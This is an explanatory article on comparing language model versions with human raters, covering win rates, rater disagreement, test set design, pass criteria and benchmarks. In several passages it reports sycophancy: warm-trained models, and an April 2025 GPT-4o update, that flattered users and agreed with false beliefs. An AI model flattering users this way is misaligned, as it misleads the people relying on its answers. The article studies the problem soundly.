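# Testing New Versions of Language Models with Human Raters Who Disagree

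## What it means to test a model version with human raters

A language model is a computer program that generates a response to a piece of text, called the prompt. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. The companies behind them change the models often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, for example, list four changes to the "Instant" model in ChatGPT between 22 January and 16 March 2026. Before releasing each change, a company has to find out whether the changed model is better than the one it would replace. A computer can check some qualities, but for many others, such as tone or tact, the only measure is what people think of the responses. People disagree with one another about these qualities, and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

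### What changes between versions

The old version is the model now in use, and the candidate version is the changed model that may replace it. Both can have the same product name, as with GPT-4o, which received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI makes a candidate version. The company starts with a base model already trained on a large body of text, then trains it on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. Next, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Separate signals may measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. A developer can therefore change the examples, the signals or the weight of each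 signal.

Some changes need no training. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before whatever the user types, and editing it can alter every response. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational.

All these changes act on one model, so a change aimed at one quality can affect others. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote the model responses in a set of real conversations in a warmer style, trained five models on the result, and gave the original and warm models the same factual questions. The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness. In one example, a user says he feels down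 and believes the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except for one small model, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed most of the damage.

Retraining by itself does not explain the result. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style, accuracy mostly held or improved. They hypothesize that warm language in human writing tends to occur alongside a reluctance to contradict, so a model that learns more of one also learns more of the other. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), also reports a test in which two models were instructed to be warm only through a system prompt. Their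 accuracy fell too, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

Commercial developers have had the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial alone, and the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company believes the changes, which included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. A year later Anthropic added one line to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, to limit response length. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure of quality, and the company removed the line four days after release.

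### What a machine can check and what needs a person

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can usually score, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer or by running code to test whether it works. Tone, usefulness, tact and judgement have no known answers to compare against. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it described tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". The company also has experienced staff spend time with each new model in what it calls "vibe checks".

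Most responses contain both kinds of quality. Advice about a medicine, for example, includes a dose, which someone can look up, and an explanation for a worried patient, which someone has to read to judge how well it is put. Judging the dose from a general impression instead of looking it up is risky. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite psychological research in which people took text that was easy to read as more likely to be true. Yet nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used impression-based rating scales to judge whether model responses were factually correct and complete.

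Users notice qualities that benchmarks miss. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* warns users that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect their work or how conversations feel. In November 2026, fans of GPT-5.6 called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. Complaints are a poor measure, however, because the people who complain are self-selected. Anthropic at first found the reports about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. In a planned test, the tester chooses the raters and asks them about responses from both versions.

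### One item, from prompt to win rate

Suppose the prompt is a request for a message to a landlord who has not returned a deposit. The old version generates three firm sentences, while the candidate version generates a longer, friendlier message with a deadline at the end. The tester places the two responses side by side in random order, labels them A and B, and hides which version produced each. The prompt and its two responses make up one item.

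A rater is anyone who judges responses, whether an expert, a paid crowd worker or a user. Here the rater makes a pairwise comparison, judging which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The main alternative is to score each response separately against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that store facts about their users, gave participants a typical set of options: "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". If the rater of the landlord message picks "B slightly better" and B came from the candidate version, the candidate has one win.

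The win rate is the share of comparisons that the candidate version wins, and it depends on what the tester does with ties. In the same study, participants compared GPT-5.2's responses with and without access to their stored personal facts. Treat the responses with access as the candidate. They won 44.1% of the comparisons, lost 34.9% and tied in 21.1%. Those figures give three different win rates:

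| Rule for ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tie is not a win | 44.1 | 44% |
| A tie is half a win | 44.1 + 21.1 ÷ 2 | 55% |
| Ties are left out | 44.1 ÷ (44.1 + 34.9) | 56% |

The same answers look like a defeat in the first row and a victory in the other two. The rule for counting ties therefore has to be part of the pass criterion, the result that the candidate version must reach. The tester sets this criterion before seeing any results. Counting a tie as half a win is common. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) did this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. Visitors can also reject both responses, which they did in 15% of the votes in the study. The researchers kept those votes as a separate outcome because two bad responses are not the same as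 two equally good ones.

### Four sources of variation

A tester who compared the same two versions again next week would probably get a different win rate, because four things can change it.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompts drawn | This week's prompts happen to include more requests for poems, which the candidate version writes well. |
| The model's own randomness | The same version generates a polite landlord letter on Monday and a curt one on Tuesday. |
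| Within-rater inconsistency | Ana prefers the short letter today and the long one on Thursday, with the same pair in front of her. |
| Between-rater disagreement | Ana always wants a table and Ben never does. |

A model's score depends partly on which prompts are drawn, because the tester has only a sample of what users might ask. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. If A has an even chance on any question drawn, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions from one draw to another. The gap of two is well within that variation, which would exist even if each model always gave the same answer to a given question. Giving both models the same questions helps, because a hard question then tends to lower both scores. Pairwise comparisons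 automatically use the same prompt for both models.

**The model's own randomness.** A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens; at zero it always takes the most probable one. Even at zero, runs of the same prompt can differ. Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

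The cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Batch size can change the order in which the computer adds up rounded numbers, which changes the total very slightly. That can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were the same. Many testers cannot even set the temperature. GPT-5 does not offer the option, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes. A test with the randomness turned down would also measure responses that ordinary users may not get.

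This randomness is substantial. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes about 11% of the variation in output quality, and 34% of the variation in quantity, to the same model responding differently to the same prompt. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the value to a user of one model's response varies between draws about as much as a model's advantage on particular prompts. With only one response from each version, a rater may therefore be comparing a lucky draw with an unlucky one. This luck partly cancels over many prompts. For example, three runs of GPT-5 on the same set of software-testing tasks each had a success rate near 96%, although the individual outputs could differ. Collecting more responses per prompt also reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of prompts.

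**Within-rater inconsistency.** Elangovan and colleagues point out that the same person may change a rating within minutes, most often when the responses are neither very good nor very bad. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who saw the same pairs of responses again after three days preferred the same one only 68% of the time.

Raters disagree with one another about formatting. From the Arena votes, Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a user of average tastes prefers a response with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time. Yet 42% of users prefer the version without the table. Emoji also have a slight advantage on average, although 46% of users dislike them.

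### Why human opinion is non-deterministic, and what to do about it

A process is non-deterministic if the same input can lead to different outputs. The term "non-deterministic human opinion" covers both changes in one rater's answers and differences in what raters want. These are hard to tell apart when each rater votes only once.

If 100 raters compare a response with a table to the same response without it, and 58 vote for the table, the count could have different causes. All 100 raters could be nearly indifferent, each with a 58% chance of choosing the table on any given day, or 58 could always want tables and 42 never want them. The tester can separate the two cases by asking everyone ten times. In the first case, most raters will choose the table about six times. In the second, 58 will choose it every time and 42 will never choose it. The Arena estimates have this uncertainty because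 the researchers treated each vote as if it came from a new person. Some of what looks like a difference between users may be one user's taste changing from one vote to the next. An agreement coefficient, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance, can't separate the two cases either if each rater has judged the item only once.

The distinction matters because repeating the question corrects only one of the two. Take a rater who really prefers the table but gives the wrong answer one time in five, at random. If she judges the item five times and the tester keeps her majority answer, that answer will be wrong only about 6% of the time. This calculation assumes that she does not simply remember her earlier choices and that her errors are random. Elangovan and colleagues separate random errors from systematic ones, which come from flaws such as unclear instructions, tasks that are too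 complex or raters who lack the necessary knowledge. A rater who misunderstands the question will misunderstand it all five times, so the tester has to improve the question instead.

If 58 people want tables and 42 do not, collecting more votes will only measure the split more precisely. A tester could recruit 10,000 raters and confirm a win rate of 58%, but the candidate version would still give 42% of users a response they like less. Depending on whom the model is for, the tester can decide whose preference counts, report the groups separately, or ask whether the model could adapt to each user. Adapting may improve results considerably. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that choosing among ten models' responses based on the prompt alone would beat the best single model 54% of the time, while choosing based on both the prompt and the user would beat it 65% of the time.

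Some stable disagreements are about facts, though. If half the raters think a response gives the right dose of a medicine and half think it does not, the tester should look up the dose.

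## Building the test set and setting the pass criteria

The test set is the collection of prompts on which a tester compares the old version and the candidate version. A tester who picks the prompts badly, or sets the pass criteria only after seeing the results, can reach the wrong decision even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Testers therefore choose the prompts and set the criteria before any rating begins.

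### From a decision to a description

The tester first writes down the decision the test will inform. Suppose a company runs an assistant for tenants, and its developers have trained a candidate version to sound warmer. "Should the candidate replace the old version for all users in March?" is a more useful question than "Is the new one better?", which doesn't specify for whom or at what. To answer the first question, the tester needs a test set that includes every common use. If the company might also release the candidate only for writing letters, the test set needs enough letters to judge them separately.

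Next, the tester describes the intended behaviour precisely enough for two people to check the same response against it. "Be supportive" is too vague. A better description is "Acknowledge the tenant's worry in one sentence, give the legal deadline, and correct any mistake about the contract." Developers working on warmth can easily forget the requirement to correct mistakes, and OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered its users, illustrates the risk.

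Users also expect things they never ask for. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of changes to real software projects where some criteria cover requirements the prompt leaves out. If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, a good response fixes both. Similarly, a letter demanding the return of a deposit should give the landlord a date to pay by, even if the tenant didn't mention one.

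### Sampling prompts and adding rare cases

The best source of prompts is usually a random sample of what people have already sent. The tester removes personal details but keeps the spelling mistakes, the earlier turns of the conversation and the vagueness, because tidying the prompts makes the test easier. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of professional work that OpenAI built. In one experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in an attached file. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower on the short prompts, largely because the model struggled to work out the missing context.

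The tester can sample messages or users. If 1% of users send a third of all messages, those users make up a third of a random sample of messages, but only 1% of a sample that takes one message per user. Sampling messages suits questions about the typical response, while sampling users suits questions about the typical user. Neither sample includes people who stopped using the assistant because the old version served them badly.

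A developer without records of use needs another basis for choosing prompts. Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and then the mainly digital occupations in each sector with the highest total earnings. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake. They argue that AI affects the economy very unevenly, so a test of the strongest models should concentrate on the fields where those models matter most. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and cybersecurity. Their argument is reasonable for tracking what the strongest models can do, but a company choosing between two versions needs prompts that resemble its own users' work, however much or little that work contributes to GDP.

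A random sample rarely contains enough of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. If 2% of the tenants' messages concern an imminent eviction, a random sample of 600 will contain about 12. The tester therefore adds more of these cases from complaints, past failures and situations that experts describe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two models, has a separate section on performance in cases users had flagged.

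A test set can also concentrate too much on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most earlier tests of conversations about mental health did so, which left developers knowing less about conversations on everyday stress or a difficult relationship. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a benchmark that covers this wider range.

After adding cases, the tester has to keep the groups separate, because the test set no longer has the same mix as real use. Here is a possible result for the tenants' assistant, counting ties as half a win:

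| Group | Share of real use | Items tested | Candidate's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 70% | 200 | 58% |
| Questions about the law | 28% | 200 | 50% |
| Imminent eviction | 2% | 200 | 35% |

The plain average over the 600 items is 48%, which suggests that the candidate is slightly worse. Weighting each group by its share of real use gives 0.70 × 58 + 0.28 × 50 + 0.02 × 35 = 55%, so users would prefer the candidate for somewhat more than half of their messages. Neither average shows that the candidate does badly with people who are about to lose their homes.

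### Three kinds of pass criterion

**An absolute floor** is a level that the candidate must reach regardless of how well the old version performs. For example, the company might require that at least 98% of responses to questions about deadlines give the right deadline. A floor suits qualities where some results are unacceptable even if the old version is no better, and it is the only option for a first release. A test that only compares models with one another can produce a winner even when none of them is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

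**No worse than the old version by a stated margin** fits qualities that the change was not meant to improve. A company may accept a small loss in these qualities in return for a model that is cheaper, faster or warmer, and the margin is the largest loss it would accept. If two equally good versions would each have a win rate of 50%, a margin of five points means that the tester must be able to rule out a win rate below 45%. This requires a statistical calculation as well as an observed win rate above 45%. Finding no clear difference is not enough, because a test with 20 items would seldom detect one.

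Losses within the margin can also add up over several releases. If five versions in a row are each two points less accurate than the one before, all five pass a three-point margin, but the fifth is ten points less accurate than the model before the first. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well as its immediate predecessor would catch this.

The criterion **better than the old version** suits the quality that the developers set out to improve. It also suits any change that costs more to run or forces users to learn new habits, because an equal result would not justify the added expense or effort. The tester should require an improvement large enough to matter, since a very large test can detect a difference that no user would notice.

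One release can need all three. For the tenants' assistant, the company could require the candidate to be better at letters, no more than five points worse at questions about the law, and no worse than the old version on evictions, with a separate floor for dangerous advice. The candidate above looks good on letters but fails on evictions. It looks acceptable on the law if 200 items are enough to rule out a win rate below 45%. If the only criterion had been "better overall", the company could have released it, because its weighted win rate was 55%.

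Every added criterion makes a sound candidate more likely to fail by chance. If a candidate has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent criteria this way, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. It is better to set criteria for a few groups chosen in advance and use the rest only to look for problems.

### Why an average cannot guard against rare failures

Suppose the old version scores 80 out of 100 on every response. The candidate scores 82 on 99% of its responses and zero on the other 1%, where it gives dangerous advice. The two-point gain on most responses outweighs the zeros, so the average rises to 81.2 and the candidate passes any test of whether the average has improved.

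The tester therefore has to count severe failures separately, and a count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails in 1% of its responses, the chance that 300 independent responses are all safe is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With no failures in 300 trials, the tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. For other test sizes, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

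A failure rate of 1% can affect many people. According to OpenAI, more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them asked one high-stakes question a week, and 1% of the responses failed badly, that would be 10,000 bad responses every week.

Testing the risky prompts directly lets the tester rule out lower failure rates with the same number of trials. Suppose the tester draws 300 prompts at random from the eviction group and finds no severe failures. The rate in that group is then probably below 1%. If severe failures happen only in that group, and the group is 2% of use, the rate over all use is probably below one in 5,000. Showing this by random sampling from all messages would take about 15,000 trials with no severe failures. The estimate assumes that the tester knows where severe failures happen, which may be wrong.

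The calculation also requires 300 separate prompts and raters who recognise every failure. Thirty prompts with ten responses each would give a good estimate of how often the model fails on those 30, but much less information about other prompts. If raters miss half of the failures at random, finding none in 300 responses rules out only failure rates above 2%.

### Turning expert judgement into a test

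Testers need experts to decide what counts as a failure in medicine, law or programming. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. The best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and often failed to ask for missing information. A subset of 1,000 harder conversations makes such weaknesses easier to see.

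**GDPval** uses pairwise comparisons instead of rubrics. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks for 44 occupations, based on work they had done. Each task includes a request, often with files, and the professional's own finished work. At least three experts reviewed each task. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

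Patwardhan and colleagues collected three responses per task from each model and had three graders judge each response, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time. Even so, graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between the two possible answers at random. When new experts re-evaluated the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in 23% of their ratings.

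Estimates of severe failures are rare, but the same second look produced one. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, meaning that someone who used the work would, for example, insult a customer or give a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons and so lost at most 61%, which means that catastrophic losses made up at most about 2% of all its work. The win rate doesn't measure this, and a version with a higher win rate could have more catastrophic losses.

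In the 2025 GDPval results, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. That score is well out of date. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

**FrontierCode.** FrontierCode tests whether the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which proposed changes to merge, would accept a model's change. For version 2.0, more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task, working from their own projects. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. A response that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets. Each task therefore has an absolute minimum standard, so elegant code cannot make up for a security hole. Averaging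 scores over many tasks can still hide the zeros, so a tester concerned with failures should report how many responses scored zero.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maintainers checked their criteria. Each maintainer played a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to pass with a wrong solution. The maintainer then wrote a correct solution that differed from the reference, to see if the criteria wrongly rejected it, and four more solutions of varying quality, to check that the scores spread out. Software tests check what a program does, and an automatic judge (a language model that rates responses in place of a person) rates qualities such as style.

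The result still depends on the maintainer's taste. In one task, the model had to replace a project's warning messages with calls to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long message and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but the maintainer had made the preferred form a blocker because a later change to the function could break the model's version. Another maintainer might only have deducted a few points. Lu and colleagues report a rate of wrongly accepted solutions 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, a competing benchmark, but this figure doesn't measure whether two maintainers would choose the same blockers.

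Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than its predecessor. Cognition's results from October 2026 include these:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |

The most interesting row is SWE-2, Cognition's own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised it in September as within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the older test. On the new test, it scores about half as high as Opus 5.5 and falls behind Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, both of which it beat on the older test. The larger tasks may have exposed a real weakness, or the developers may have come to know the older test too well. Cognition deserves credit for publishing the drop, since it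 runs the test and also has a model in it.

### When a test rejects correct answers

Expert review does not guarantee a sound test. SWE-bench Verified was once the standard programming benchmark. Each problem has a reported bug and hidden software tests, and the model's fix must pass all the tests. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

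By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and that they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing a correct fix. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. In 18.8% the tests were too broad, checking for things that were not in the description. One problem described a single bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

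The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 tended to fail, but that is still 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If a model could not pass any of those fairly, its highest possible score without cheating would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that. The test's flaws therefore probably explain some of the apparent slowdown in progress. Since OpenAI audited only problems that a model tended to fail, it would also have missed most tests that accept wrong answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

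Rubrics for human raters can have the same faults. A rubric is too narrow if it requires a tenant's letter to name a particular law even when the letter states the tenant's right correctly in plain words. It is too wide if it requires advice about compensation when the tenant asked only for a letter. When a response that seems good keeps failing, the tester should check the item before blaming the model.

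### Hidden items and replacements

The second fault OpenAI found was that models had seen some of the answers. The bugs and their fixes were public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited one problem and its fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling a detail from the software's release notes.

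OpenAI now recommends that testers write new items privately, and names GDPval as an example. Yet it has released the prompts and files for the 220 GDPval tasks behind the published scores. The release leaves out the human experts' finished work, which reduces the risk, but future models could still train on the prompts. Cognition has kept the FrontierCode tasks private.

Test items can leak even if the model is never trained on them. A developer who reads the failures and edits the system prompt until they disappear has fitted the model to those items. A tester can guard against this by keeping perhaps a third of the items hidden from the developers. Suppose the candidate wins 62% of the comparisons on the 400 visible items and 53% on the 200 hidden ones. If the tester divided the items at random, most of that gap probably comes from the fitting, and 53% is the better guide to what users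 will get. The hidden items also become less reliable with use, because each time the developers learn the result and try again, they learn a little about what is in them.

The tester should replace leaked items and retire most items that every recent version does well on, since these use up ratings without separating the versions. A few easy items are worth keeping in a separate group to check for basic failures. After any replacement, the old version and the candidate both have to answer the new set. Otherwise, the difference in their scores would mainly reflect the difference between the tests. Opus 5.5, for example, scored nine points lower on FrontierCode 2.0 than on 1.1 because the tasks changed.

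### Choosing prompts on which the versions differ

Two versions of one model often give nearly the same response, and a rater can only call it a tie. One way to save money is to show raters the prompts on which the versions differ most. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tested this on small, now obsolete models. They drew 100 prompts from each of five collections and had pairs of models respond. Up to ten people judged each pair's responses.

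To rank the prompts, the researchers used the probabilities that each model had given to the tokens of its own response. One of their measures, called KL divergence, is

KL = Σ p_A × log(p_A ÷ p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the two models' probabilities at the same position in their responses, rescaled to add up to one, and the sum is over all positions. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The raters' answers then showed whether the prompts at the top of the ranking produced fewer ties than a random selection.

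In the best case, a comparison of two sizes of the model Flan-T5, the top fifth of the prompts had 54% fewer ties. The reduction was 22% for two sizes of another model, Dolly, and ties rose by 1% when the researchers compared the larger Flan-T5 with the larger Dolly. Models from different families differ visibly on most prompts anyway, so there is less to gain. Comparing a candidate with its predecessor is closer to the Flan-T5 case, where the method worked well.

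The formula compares the probabilities each model assigned to its own words, and doesn't directly measure quality. Boubdir and colleagues give an example in which two models were asked to write a sentence using "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit". One described a girl jumping into a pool, and the other warned against swimming without a swimsuit. The sentences have little in common, but both complete the task, and a rater would call it a tie. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which a tester may not have for a commercial model.

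Rating only the prompts on which the two versions respond differently can overstate how much the candidate improves on typical prompts. Suppose that on 800 of 1,000 typical prompts the two versions respond almost identically. The candidate wins 10% of those comparisons, loses 10% and ties the rest, for a win rate of 50% with ties counted as half. On the other 200 it wins 60%, loses 30% and ties 10%, for a win rate of 65%. A tester who rates only those 200 saves 800 ratings and reports 65%, but the win rate across all the prompts is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%, which better reflects what users will experience.

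The selection can reverse the result. If the candidate won 54% of the time on the 800 unselected prompts and 40% on the 200 selected ones, it would win 51% overall but appear to fail the selected test. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method may over-represent some kinds of prompt, and recommend it for deciding which prompts to rate first, not which to leave out.

A tester can keep much of the saving by also rating a random sample of the similar prompts. Rating all 200 differing prompts and a random 100 of the other 800 takes 300 ratings instead of 1,000. Weighting the two groups by their real shares then gives an estimate of the 53% that users will see, though sampling only 100 of the 800 adds some uncertainty. The 200 differing prompts are still worth reading individually, because users are most likely to notice the model's changes there.

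## Wording the question and instructing the raters

The same rater can favour the old version under one form of question about the responses and the candidate under another, so the tester should choose the form when setting the pass criteria.

### Four forms of question

In the landlord example, the tenant's prompt says that she moved out on 1 March and that her deposit was £900. The old version's letter reads: "I moved out on 1 March. You still have my £900 deposit. Return it, or I will go to court." The candidate's letter thanks the landlord for two happy years, asks him to send the deposit of £950 by 30 April, and says the tenant would be sorry to have to go to court. The same rater could judge the two letters like this:

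| Form of question | Old version | Candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score from 1 to 5 for each letter alone | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| "Which letter is better?" | | Chosen | Candidate |
| Rubric: states the amount, sets a date, says what happens otherwise, is polite | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Candidate |
| Marked errors: 5 points if major, 1 if minor | 2 (no date, abrupt) | 5 (wrong amount) | Old version |

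Both letters seem good when read separately, but the old version's letter looks curt beside the new one. The rubric covers whether the letter states an amount, but not whether the amount is right. The rater checked the new letter against the prompt only when marking errors, and then noticed that the amount it requests is £50 too high.

A single score measures how good a response seems by itself. It is quick to collect, and it suits checking whether a response meets a minimum standard because it needs no second response. Its main weakness is that people use scales differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that on a scale from 0 to 100, one rater may stay between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. If different people score the two versions, the version with the more lenient raters has an advantage. Having every rater score both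 versions removes most of this problem.

Rounding can reverse a result. Suppose a rater values responses on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but has to give whole numbers, so she rounds up. She values the old version's two responses at 3.0 each, so they score 3 and 3. She values the candidate's at 2.1 and 3.1, so they score 3 and 4. The candidate has the higher average score (3.5 against 3.0), although she values its responses less on average (2.6 against 3.0). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that this can happen only when the true averages are close, which is common when one model is a small update of the other.

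A pairwise comparison doesn't need a rating scale, but it measures only which response is better, and both may be bad. The tester also has to decide whether to allow ties. If ties aren't allowed, a rater who sees no difference has to choose anyway, perhaps based on something as trivial as the position of the responses. But allowing ties lets a rater in a hurry call everything a tie.

Raters call ties much more often on some questions than on others. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The raters called 14% of the pairs a tie on overall quality, 72% on truthfulness and 95% on safety. On naturalness, ties made up 2.5% of the judgements in Hindi and 95% in French. Only 15 people covered all seven languages, so the gap may reflect what a few raters took "tie" to mean. The instructions should define a tie, for example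 as "you would be equally happy to send either letter".

A rubric measures whether a response meets stated requirements, which helps developers see what to fix. In 10% of the pairs in PRIMEAPE, raters preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another, which a single question would have hidden. Collecting this detail is expensive, though, because raters took an average of 12 minutes to judge each pair on five criteria and write their reasons. They earned $25 an hour, so each pair cost $5, and one rater's judgement of each of 600 items would cost $3,000. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a 2026 paper on testing changes to prompts, gives a rough figure of $1,000 or more per 1,000 human evaluations.

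A rubric can fail because it leaves out something important or because raters let one quality influence their view of another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) showed raters some responses that a model had written to a different prompt. These were irrelevant to the prompt on the screen but no less accurate. Raters still marked them as having more factual errors, probably because a response that seemed bad overall also seemed likely to be wrong.

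Marking individual errors shows how many faults a response has, where they are and how serious they are. This gives developers the most detail, but it takes time and skilled raters. The raters may disagree about where an error begins or whether it is major. An error count also doesn't measure what a response does well, so a dull letter with no mistakes scores better than a persuasive one with a spelling error.

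### Evidence on scoring and comparing

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people judge more reliably by scoring or by comparing. In 2022, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the five-point scale on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a model from 2020. They expected 90 crowd workers to prefer each size to the next smaller one, to prefer the human stories to the smallest model's, and to see no difference between the human stories and the largest model's. The average scores matched only two of these five expectations.

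The researchers also asked raters to read five stories from each source and estimate the percentage chance that one source was the better writer. The answers matched all five expectations, but one of the five was that there would be no difference, a result that even an insensitive question can produce. The scale also separated the human stories from the smallest model's more clearly than the percentage question did. Because raters judged whole sources, the experiment did not test ordinary pairwise comparisons of single responses.

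In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge news translated from Chinese to English and from English to German. For each language pair, the researchers chose five pairs of translation systems of similar quality, which makes the task resemble comparing two versions of one model. The same three translators judged each document in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and ranking two side by side without marking errors.

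The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Ranking, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
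| Time per translation | | About 20% more | About 60% less |

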